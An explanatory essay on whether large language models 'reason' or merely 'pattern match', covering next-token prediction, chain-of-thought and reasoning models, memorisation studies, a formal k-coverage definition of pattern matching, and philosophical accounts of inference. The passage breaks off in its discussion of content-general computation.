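# "Pattern Matching" and "Reasoning" as Descriptions of What Large Language Models Do

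## How language models work and where the two descriptions come from

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. People who study or debate these models tend to describe what they do in one of two ways. Some say the models reason, in something like the sense in which a person works through a problem. Others say they only match patterns, producing text that resembles the text they learned from. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the disagreement "starkly polarized", with one researcher considering a system intelligent and another considering the same system a fluent pattern-matching device.

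### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". To get a whole answer, the software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and adds it to the end of the text. The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers.

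The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations whose results depend on numerical weights. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that first brought the technology wide attention, has 175 billion weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over web pages, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Most current models use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the calculation for one token use information from other tokens, so the network can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

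Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on curated examples of requests with good responses and then on people's rankings of alternative responses. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects to calling the finished product a next-token predictor, because predicting internet text is just one stage of its training. That is correct about the training, but the finished model still produces its answer one token at a time, so the phrase remains true of the output. Much of the disagreement over the phrase arises because some people have the training in mind and others the output.

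### Autocomplete and parrots

The deflationary labels date from the period when training consisted mostly of pretraining. Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3* (2020), a blog post with an excerpt from a newspaper column, described GPT-3 as a model "designed to perform autofill", one that guesses what text ought to come next. The column was enthusiastic and called the model surprisingly powerful. The comparison with a phone's autocomplete became a put-down only when people added "just" or "glorified".

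Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" as a criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the risks of building ever larger language models. Most of the paper concerns energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and research effort that they considered misdirected. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how those forms tend to combine but "without any reference to meaning".

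Their argument starts from how people use language. A speaker has something to communicate and considers what the listener knows and wants. A language model's training data contain only the form of language, the strings of text, and the model never shares a thought with a listener. Bender and colleagues therefore argue that no communicative intent lies behind its output, and that readers who find the output coherent supply the coherence themselves because they habitually treat fluent text as somebody's message. They also cite studies in which removing accidental cues from language tests showed how much the models had relied on them.

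People have often used the phrase "stochastic parrot" more broadly than the paper did. The paper is about meaning and understanding, and barely addresses whether a model could work out the answer to a mathematical problem. Its evidence came from models such as BERT and GPT-3, which predate today's chatbots. It also describes models as "stitching together" language, which implies recombination, whereas a parrot repeats whole utterances. The phrase still spread. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

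The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton disputes the description of language models as autocomplete. He argues that anything really good at predicting the next word has to understand what people are saying, so training a system to predict forces it to understand. A statistician quotes this argument in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) and disagrees, starting from the personal experience that a fair amount of what a researcher contributes in meetings is itself glorified autocomplete, in the style of a well-trained chatbot. Hinton's argument is about what very good prediction would require. It does not establish how well a particular model predicts, or whether a simpler method might predict nearly as well.

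By then the labels had become more or less interchangeable. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on a discussion forum, lists descriptions of the models as "just" shallow pattern matchers, "just" look-up tables and "just" autocomplete engines, and grants that there is some truth in each. It objects to the word "just", which suggests that the models learn by rote and cannot cope with anything unfamiliar. Whether they can cope with unfamiliar material has to be tested.

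### Chain of thought, and the word "reasoning"

Describing language models as "reasoning" became common because of a technique in which the model writes down intermediate results. The software feeds each new token back into the model, so later tokens can depend on those results. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of early work, notes that Nye and colleagues had tried this with "scratchpads" of intermediate computations, mainly for computer programs.

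Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned it into a general method and gave it its current name, chain-of-thought prompting. At the time, people usually prompted a model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new question. Wei and colleagues added worked steps to the sample answers. In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model is asked how many it has now. When the sample answers had no steps, the model answered 27. When they included steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a standard set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

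They also tested two simpler explanations for the gain. One was that the extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation before it answers. But when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps at all. The other was that the steps help by calling up relevant knowledge, in which case they should help in any position, but the gain also disappeared when the model wrote them after the answer. In those models, then, both the content of the steps and their place before the answer mattered. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion weights, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps that lowered their scores.

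A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked samples were not strictly necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. Worked samples still did better (48.7% on GSM8K with eight samples), and the added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

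The titles of both 2022 papers describe language models as reasoning. Højer (2025) traces this usage in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. The papers introducing GPT-2 and GPT-3 had called those models learners, and by 2022 the literature was calling such models reasoners. In his view, "reasoning" had come to refer to the format of a model's output, although the word is usually defined as a logical process. Neither 2022 paper examined how the network arrived at the steps it wrote, which supports his view. But writing the steps also changed the models' answers, enough to quadruple a score, and any account of the models has to explain why. Wei and colleagues were more careful in their text than in their title. They noted that imitating a person's train of thought does not show that the network is "actually 'reasoning'", and left the question open.

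### Reasoning models

These prompting methods did not change the model's weights. Developers next used reinforcement learning to train models to write long, useful chains of thought without special prompting. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, on a single try, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for the reinforcement learning and as it let the model write for longer before answering. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, and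 gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024), made "reasoning" part of the product's name. o1 is now obsolete, but "reasoning model" is the industry's ordinary term for a model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers, and people can use it without taking a view on whether the model reasons.

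OpenAI did not publish its recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets it out in enough detail to follow. For each problem the researchers had the model produce 16 attempts. A program gave a reward for a correct final answer, which it could check against the known solution or by running code on test cases, and another for laying out the attempt in the required form, with the working first and the answer after it. Nobody graded the working. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward r with those of the rest of the group:

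Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, the rest score 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

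The method needs a starting model that already gets the right answer some of the time, because if all the attempts fail, there is nothing to learn from. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the work for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He describes training as turning an occasional right guess into the most probable one.

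During training, DeepSeek's first version improved its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its own work. The researchers called this an "aha moment" and took it as evidence that the model had developed reflective reasoning on its own. Kambhampati disagrees. Training rewarded every token in a successful attempt, including dead ends, so he finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and then conclude that the system "learned something about the process".

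The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* argues that reinforcement learning is proving the autocomplete critics wrong. It does refute the claim that a model can only imitate text it has been given, because the model was rewarded for correct answers and had no human solutions to copy. It is weaker evidence against the broader charge of pattern matching, since rewarding correct answers favours any method that produces them.

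### What the dispute is about

As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard for them in 2025, and they have settled open problems in mathematics and computer science. Anyone who now follows the field closely can see that the dispute is not about whether the models are useful or can solve hard problems, and anyone who describes what they do as "pattern matching" today has to mean a kind of pattern matching that can do these things.

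The remaining disagreement is about what kind of process produces a model's answers and how far people can rely on it. Science News quotes Kambhampati as saying that researchers who call a model's behaviour reasoning mean that it does well on reasoning benchmarks, while laypeople may assume that a model with the right answers must have followed the right process. On the cafeteria problem, one model might output 9 because its training data contained many almost identical problems. Another might output 9 because it carries out a subtraction and an addition that would work for any numbers in any story. Nobody could distinguish the two models by their answers to this problem, but the first would fail on a sufficiently unusual one.

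## What "pattern matching" means

People use "pattern matching" for processes of very different power, so how unusual a problem must be before a pattern-matching model fails on it depends on which kind the model does. The weakest kind just looks up a stored reply. Stronger kinds can answer questions that never appeared in the training data, and researchers can use a formal definition from 2025 to calculate which questions those are.

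### Looking up a stored reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. A simple machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine, now known as Blockhead, would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed within the hour. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance.

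Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. If Block is right, an hour of conversation could never reveal that a machine with a complete list lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

No real list could be complete, however. If a 100-word conversation had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any lookup machine that someone could build would answer its stored questions perfectly but could not answer any others, including a stored question with one word changed.

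Language models do not fit this description, partly because they lack the storage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small models by training them on random strings of tokens. One random string doesn't help predict another, so a model can get better at predicting the training strings only by storing information about them. The researchers calculated how many bits were saved by using the trained model to compress the strings, and counted those as bits stored. As they added more strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the network's numerical weights). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text, which leaves roughly 0.002 bits of storage per token.

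The exact rate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small models on a different task, though there too storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even a rate a hundred times higher than 3.6 bits per parameter would leave only a fifth of a bit per token, too little to store the text. In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe a trade-off between storing answers, which uses up parameters, and using a general rule for addition, which takes little space but needs more computation each time.

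Models also write text that is not in their training data. Researchers check this by searching the training data for every run of n consecutive words in a model's output. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that runs of more than six words were almost always new in the models of that time, although two- and three-word runs were new less often than in human writing. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran a similar check on models with public training data. When the chat version of OLMo-7B wrote lines of poetry, 87% of its six-word runs were absent from the training data, compared with 46% for the human-written lines. For story endings, the figures were 68% and 64%. On a score that combined originality and quality, the models without chat training did worse on average than the human writers.

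A text can contain new runs of words without being very original, since changing one name in a stored sentence can create six new six-word runs. But a model that produces new runs is not only returning stored replies.

Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data exactly. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) describes a model that reproduced a long block of code for importing Linux libraries, which occurs 213,000 times in its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for copies of 200 books in 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, because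 a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would get all 50 right only 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and given the first few words of the latter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. A novel takes up less than a megabyte, so a large model has room for a few. Lookup is therefore a good description of how a model recites a famous book, but not of how it answers most questions.

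### Filling a template

A template has fixed parts and gaps. Block describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It searches the user's sentence for keywords and inserts parts of the sentence into a template. Given "You don't agree with me", it swaps the pronouns and replies "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It can do this with sentences nobody has typed before, so even this simple program is more than a lookup table.

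A template for the cafeteria problem might be "has A, uses B, buys C: answer A − B + C". It would give the right answer for any numbers in a story of that form. It would also make a characteristic mistake, which is to apply the formula to a story that matches the wording but needs different arithmetic. If the cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 pears for lunch and buys 6 more apples, the template still gives 9, but the cafeteria now has 29 apples.

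Nobody writes templates into a language model, although training could produce a great many of them. Today's models are unlikely to rely on templates for whole answers, because they complete programming tasks that would take a person a day, and no template could fit a solution that long and detailed. They might instead combine many small templates, which is harder to rule out. But then most of what a model does would be choosing and combining templates, and the word "template" does not explain how it does that.

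### Interpolating between examples

Someone who knows that a 2-kilometre taxi ride costs $8 and a 4-kilometre ride costs $12 can guess that a 3-kilometre ride will cost about $10. This is interpolation, estimating a case that lies between known ones. Guessing the price of a 300-kilometre ride is extrapolation, and the guess goes wrong if the company charges differently for long trips. For language models, Millière and Buckner use interpolation to mean handling cases sufficiently similar to the training examples, and extrapolation to mean handling cases with few or no similar training examples. They say the more sophisticated sceptics think that models largely succeed at interpolation but do not reliably extrapolate.

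This view predicts that accuracy will fall as questions get further from the training data. Testing it requires a way to measure that distance, but Millière and Buckner's definition refers only to "an appropriate notion of similarity". For example, the sum of two 30-digit numbers that nobody has ever added may be unlike every sum in the training data if we compare digits, but it is the same as all of them if we compare the procedures that solve them. If critics pick the measure after seeing the results, they can call every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation, so the view no longer predicts anything.

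Whether today's models fit the description also depends on how we measure similarity to the training data. The open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 had no solutions in the training data, so the models extrapolated if we measure similarity by solution. But the proofs may have used familiar methods, and a critic who measures similarity by method could argue that the models did not extrapolate.

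### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". He argues that, unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources with no guarantee of reproducing any of them. He thinks this mixing explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements. He grants that seeing patterns in problems is valuable and that people do it too, but he argues that using a pattern as a shortcut is not reasoning unless the system can also establish that the shortcut is correct.

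He illustrates the difficulty of testing for this with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have shown how the candidate thought. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised interview questions.

If a model relies on a problem's wording to produce its answer, renaming the objects and actions should make it less accurate, even though the problem's logic is unchanged. Kambhampati's group tested this in 2023 on planning problems, including some about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems in their original form, but far fewer when the researchers disguised the names. Ordinary planning programs can still solve the renamed problems. The result supported Kambhampati's account of GPT-4, though that model is now obsolete.

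Kambhampati also says that when developers train a model on planning problems and it gets better at them, they have only turned planning into retrieval from memory. That may be true in a given case, but if it were true of every improvement from training, a higher score alone could never count against his view. The renaming test matters because a model could pass it, which would be evidence against his view.

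*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports Kambhampati's current position. He places approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He applies the idea to reasoning models too, treating their written steps as cues that help bring up a good answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that his company's model reasons "like a human would" and dismissed one well-known set of negative results as a quirk of obsolete models. Both men agree that the models solve hard problems. Approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati now uses the term, is therefore compatible with a great deal of success, which makes it hard to say what it rules out.

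The difficulty is the word "approximate". Kambhampati calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". An ordinary n-gram model predicts a word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text, and he puts n at roughly 3,001 for the model behind the original ChatGPT. But hardly any passage of 3,000 tokens occurs twice, so an ordinary n-gram model of that size would have nothing to count for almost every prompt. A language model has to treat different passages as alike, and a theory of pattern matching should specify which ones.

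### Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as swapping one piece of an input for another that has behaved in the same way. Suppose that each problem consists of two numbers to multiply and then a final step, and that the training data contain three examples:

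- 6, 4, add 1 → 25
- 8, 3, add 1 → 25
- 6, 4, subtract 2 → 22

The new question is "8, 3, subtract 2". In the training data, "6, 4" and "8, 3" shared one context, "add 1", and produced the same output there. The learner therefore swaps "8, 3" for "6, 4", finds the third example and answers 22. The answer is correct, although the learner has not multiplied anything and the number 24 never appeared in its training data.

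In the general definition, an input is a sequence of tokens of fixed length, f gives the correct output for each input, and D is the set of training inputs. Take two fragments, a and a′, that can fill the same positions. They share a context whenever D contains two inputs that have a and a′ in those positions and are identical everywhere else. The fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if they meet two conditions:

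1. They share at least k different contexts in D.
2. In every context they share, f gives the same output for both.

In the example, k is 1. If the data also contained "6, 4, double → 48" and "8, 3, double → 48", the fragments would be functionally 2-equivalent. They would not be equivalent if their outputs differed in even one shared context.

The *k-coverage* of D is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from some training input by swapping equivalent fragments one or more times. Pattern matching in this sense works only on inputs inside the coverage. "12, 2, subtract 2" is outside it because "12, 2" shares no context with any other fragment, though anyone who can multiply will still get 22.

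Coverage depends on the training data and k, not on the model. Researchers who have the data can therefore work out before a test which questions substitution could answer, which they cannot do with the looser senses of "pattern matching".

### What small models did

Real multiplication gives a learner other regularities to use, such as 6 × 4 = 4 × 6. To remove them, Chang and colleagues replaced the arithmetic with random tables. Their main task has the form

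t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where each x is one of 50 tokens. The table f₁ assigns a random token to each of the 2,500 possible pairs, and f₂ does the same for the result of the first step and x₃. The researchers set aside 30% of the entries in each table and drew 10,000 training examples from combinations of the rest. They then trained a network from scratch, using the design of the early model GPT-2 with 96 million parameters. The training examples showed the three input tokens and the final output, but not the result of the first step.

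One set of test questions combined familiar table entries in new ways. For each question, the researchers found the largest k at which it was still inside coverage. This k measures how many shared contexts supported the necessary swaps, and accuracy rose strongly with it. The network learned well-supported questions quickly but still lagged on poorly supported ones late in a run of 50,000 passes through the data.

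A single shared context is not enough to show that two pairs are interchangeable. Two random pairs have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same result in the first step. If their results differ, the second table still has a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same output in a particular context. So when two pairs match in the only context they share, they are about as likely to be interchangeable as to match by luck. After matches in two shared contexts, the probability that they are interchangeable is about 98%.

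Other test questions needed at least one table entry that the researchers had set aside. On these the network stayed at about 1 in 50, the level of random guessing, however long it trained. The entries are random, so even a brilliant mathematician with the same examples would do no better. The result confirms that substitution was the only way to get the answer. It does not show that a network would miss another way if there were one.

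The researchers also measured how much data a network needs to answer at least 99% of the new combinations correctly. With n tokens, the required number of examples grows roughly as nᶜ. They proved that for a learner restricted to k-coverage, c = 2.5 − 0.5/k, so c is 2 when k is 1, 2.25 when k is 2, and approaches 2.5 as k increases. The measured exponents were 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for 96 million and 2.28 for 1.5 billion. At 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. Making the network about 20 times larger did not lower the exponent. On a three-step version of the task, training the network to write out intermediate results lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

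Substitution worked much less well when x₂ affected the second step directly as well as through the first. Two pairs with the same first result are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂, so fewer swaps are available. The network did not reach full accuracy on new combinations even after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible ones, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better.

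The main task also had about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar entries, and training on about 20,000 of them was enough for complete success on new ones. The network could therefore answer about 40,000 questions it had never seen, in a task designed so that substitution was the only way to do it. This undermines two common arguments, one from each side of the dispute: that a model must have reasoned if it correctly answers a question that was not in its training data, and that a model that only matches patterns will fail on everything new. To distinguish reasoning from pattern matching, a test has to use questions outside coverage that a general method could still answer.

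### Generalising beyond coverage

Chang and colleagues name two other kinds of generalisation that could allow a learner to answer such questions. *Function property-based generalisation* uses a property that an operation has for all inputs. For example, a learner that treats the order of the factors as irrelevant can answer "3, 8, subtract 2" from what it learned about "8, 3, subtract 2", even if "3, 8" never occurred in training. Another example is ignoring a part of the input that never affects the output.

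*Shared-operator generalisation* means using an operation learned in one place somewhere else. In 2 × 4 × 3, the first step gives 8 and the second is 8 × 3. A learner can use what it learned about 8 × 3 as a first step if it uses the same multiplication procedure in both steps, but not if it learned each step separately.

The researchers call this list preliminary. Because they chose random tables with neither kind of regularity, their experiments provide no evidence about how well language models do either of these things.

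They suggest that reliance on substitution may explain some known failures. A model trained on "B is a parent of A" may fail to infer that A is a child of B. Their framework predicts this failure if the training data never show the two forms behaving alike. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after other researchers had found the failure, and they did not calculate the coverage of any real model's training data.

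### From toy tasks to the web

That calculation would be difficult. The definition requires inputs of fixed length with one correct output each, while web text varies in length and usually allows many continuations. The consistency condition is also too strict for ordinary language. "Paris" and "the capital of France" are interchangeable after "I flew to", but not before "has five letters", and under the definition one such conflict cancels the equivalence everywhere. Someone would have to loosen the condition and then apply it to trillions of tokens that most companies do not publish. Chang and colleagues leave the extension to natural data for future work.

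The web also contains the regularities that they removed. The same fact appears in many roles, and the same arithmetic in many problems, so training on web text allows a model to learn general properties and reusable operations, and rewards it for doing so. They acknowledge that modern models show abilities that seem "far beyond what pattern matching alone can do". The largest network in their experiments was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so their exponents are a poor basis for predicting how much data a current model needs.

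One qualitative result probably does carry over. A combination made entirely of familiar parts can still have little support if those parts have rarely appeared in contexts that show what they can replace. A model that relies on substitution should therefore be less dependable on rare combinations than on common ones, even when it has seen every part many times. Researchers can test this prediction without the full training data by keeping the solution method the same and making the combination less common.

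## What "reasoning" means

Some philosophers reserve the word "reasoning" for a thinker who sees that a conclusion follows from what came before it. Others apply it to a hunting lion. To compare their accounts, suppose that someone asks a language model two questions:

- If Tom is a cat, then Tom has whiskers. Tom is a cat. Does Tom have whiskers?
- If Tom is a borp, then Tom has a fendle. Tom is a borp. Does Tom have a fendle?

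The answer to both is yes, by modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". This imaginary model says yes about the cat and no about the borp, and it also gets other familiar words right and other invented words wrong. Today's best models should find both questions easy, but we would expect these mixed results from a learner that only swaps fragments that have behaved alike. "Borp" never occurred in its training data, so it could not have learned there that "borp" and "cat" are interchangeable. Did the model reason about the cat?

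### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers a person who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. The person knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and so concludes that they are wet. Boghossian holds that this is an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

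One thought can follow another without any inference. *Inference and Experience*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that a mind might "just blankly move" from the premises of a modus ponens argument to its conclusion, unaware of any connection between them. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressed person who, whenever they notice they are having fun, goes on to think about how much people suffer. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the person has not inferred it. Boghossian argues that when someone does infer a conclusion, the premises become their reason for it. Other people can then call the reason good or bad, and hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly.

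The usual objection comes from Lewis Carroll's short 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Carroll's characters discuss a triangle, but the argument also works with the cat. The Tortoise accepts (A) that if Tom is a cat, Tom has whiskers, and (B) that Tom is a cat. It does not yet accept (Z) that Tom has whiskers. Achilles asks it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise agrees, but asks why it should move from A, B and C to Z. Achilles now needs it to accept (D) that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. He can keep adding statements forever without getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

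The taking condition seems to require the same endless list. If taking A and B to support Z is a belief, the thinker apparently has to use that belief to infer Z, and so must also take A, B and that belief together to support Z. Boghossian sees a similar problem, since a thinker might also need an inference to come to take the premises to support the conclusion.

Boghossian now thinks he can answer both problems. He says people arrive at the basic takings by intuition. It simply strikes them that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He also says a general state of mind can guide what someone does without further inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left does not have to reason from that intention before each stroke. The example shows that the regress has to stop somewhere. But if a general intention can lead straight to a stroke,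 a critic can ask why "if Tom is a cat, Tom has whiskers" and "Tom is a cat" could not lead straight to the conclusion. Boghossian would reply that nothing would then distinguish the inference from the depressive's habit.

Several philosophers dispute or revise the taking condition, which says that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, concludes that the condition should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that it may be coherent but argues that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Others try to make taking less intellectual. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes that a feeling, of the kind that helps people monitor their own thinking, can replace a belief that the conclusion follows. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in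 Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective form of taking as part of a comparison of inference in people and other animals.

On Boghossian's own version, the model did not reason about the cat. In 2018 he excluded "machine inferences" because people do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning and at most blame whoever designed, built or used them. He does count young children as reasoning, such as a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees a girl's bicycle against a tree and works out that she must be hiding behind a different tree. He says the taking is tacit in quick inferences like this, where nobody notices it. His verdict on the model does not depend on its accuracy, so it would be the same if the model had answered every question correctly, including the one about the borp.

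### Whether models have beliefs

If we keep the taking condition but drop the demand for responsibility, whether models reason still depends on whether they have beliefs or suppositions, because Boghossian defines this kind of inference as a movement between them. If language models have no such attitudes, they cannot reason in this sense, as Millière and Buckner point out, and no logic test is needed to settle the question.

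Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, checked language models against the main philosophical theories of mental representation. They found strong evidence that the models have internal states that represent the world. On nearly every theory, having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. They saw possible signs of such dispositions in the models' behaviour in games, but judged the evidence inconclusive.

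Cappelen and Dever, as described by Millière and Buckner, think the question is easier. They start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions is also justified in saying that it has beliefs. On their view, the imaginary model believes that Tom has whiskers.

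Herrmann and Levinstein would want to look inside the model. They propose four conditions for a belief-like state: it tracks the truth, it is consistent with the model's other belief-like states, researchers can detect it by the same method whatever the subject matter, and the model uses it to produce its output. Current methods do not meet this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann tested tools trained to detect which statements a model represents as true, and the tools did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The fault may lie in the tools rather than the models, so the result does not settle whether models have beliefs.

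### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that Boghossian's account starts at too high a level of thought, because people make many inferences without being aware of them. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images. This made q come to mind more readily. Flashing q did not do the same for p, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between p and q should work in both directions, so the result suggests that people were unconsciously applying modus ponens.

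Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a bare inferential transition. A move from one mental state to another qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are "discursive", meaning that they have parts arranged as words are in a sentence. A picture of a banana does not qualify, because any piece of it is just a smaller picture.
2. The system has a built-in rule that leads from states with the first structure to states with the second. The rule ignores what the states are about, apart from logical words such as "if" and "not".
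3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the move.

A rule is built in if the system follows it whenever nothing interferes. The system does not have to represent the rule anywhere, so it has no extra premise to reason from, and Carroll's regress never starts. One way to separate inference from association is to look at what would undo each. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a given banana is yellow. An association does not respond to evidence this way and fades only when the person repeatedly meets one thing without the other.

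The cat question is a poor test by this standard. Cats and whiskers occur together so often in text that a model could answer yes without using the "if" sentence. A better question would begin "If Tom is a cat, then Tom has a passport".

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the model's answers to the borp question do not show that it lacks a rule for modus ponens. They distinguish competence from performance, and say that a mind can have a built-in rule that correctly describes only a small percentage of its transitions, because other processes keep interfering. The answers therefore do not settle whether the model made a bare inferential transition about the cat.

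This makes the account hard to test, since a defender can attribute any failure to interference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum limit this defense by requiring the interference to come from another system or from a lower level, as when a blow to the head disrupts someone's thinking. A researcher could look for such interference. The demand for sentence-like states is more controversial. Some philosophers and scientists deny that human thought has this form. A language model reads sentences but calculates with long lists of numbers, and it is unresolved whether those numbers have the required structure. Millière and Buckner leave the question open even for small networks that have learned a general procedure.

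### Content-specific and content-general steps

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) distinguishes content-specific from content-general computation, a distinction that requires neither sentence-like states nor rules of logic. It depends on why a computational step is reliable, meaning that true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A step is content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things its inputs and outputs represent. For example, a network that labels photographs has learned to match one range of pixel patterns with "train" and another with "cherry", and the first pairing can't be used to work out the second. A step is content-general (Shea writes "non-content-specific") if it is reliable because the system carries out the same procedure on any input. Shea's example is "All sparrows fly,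 Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies". The same procedure would work for "All trout swim, Abe is a trout, therefore Abe swims".

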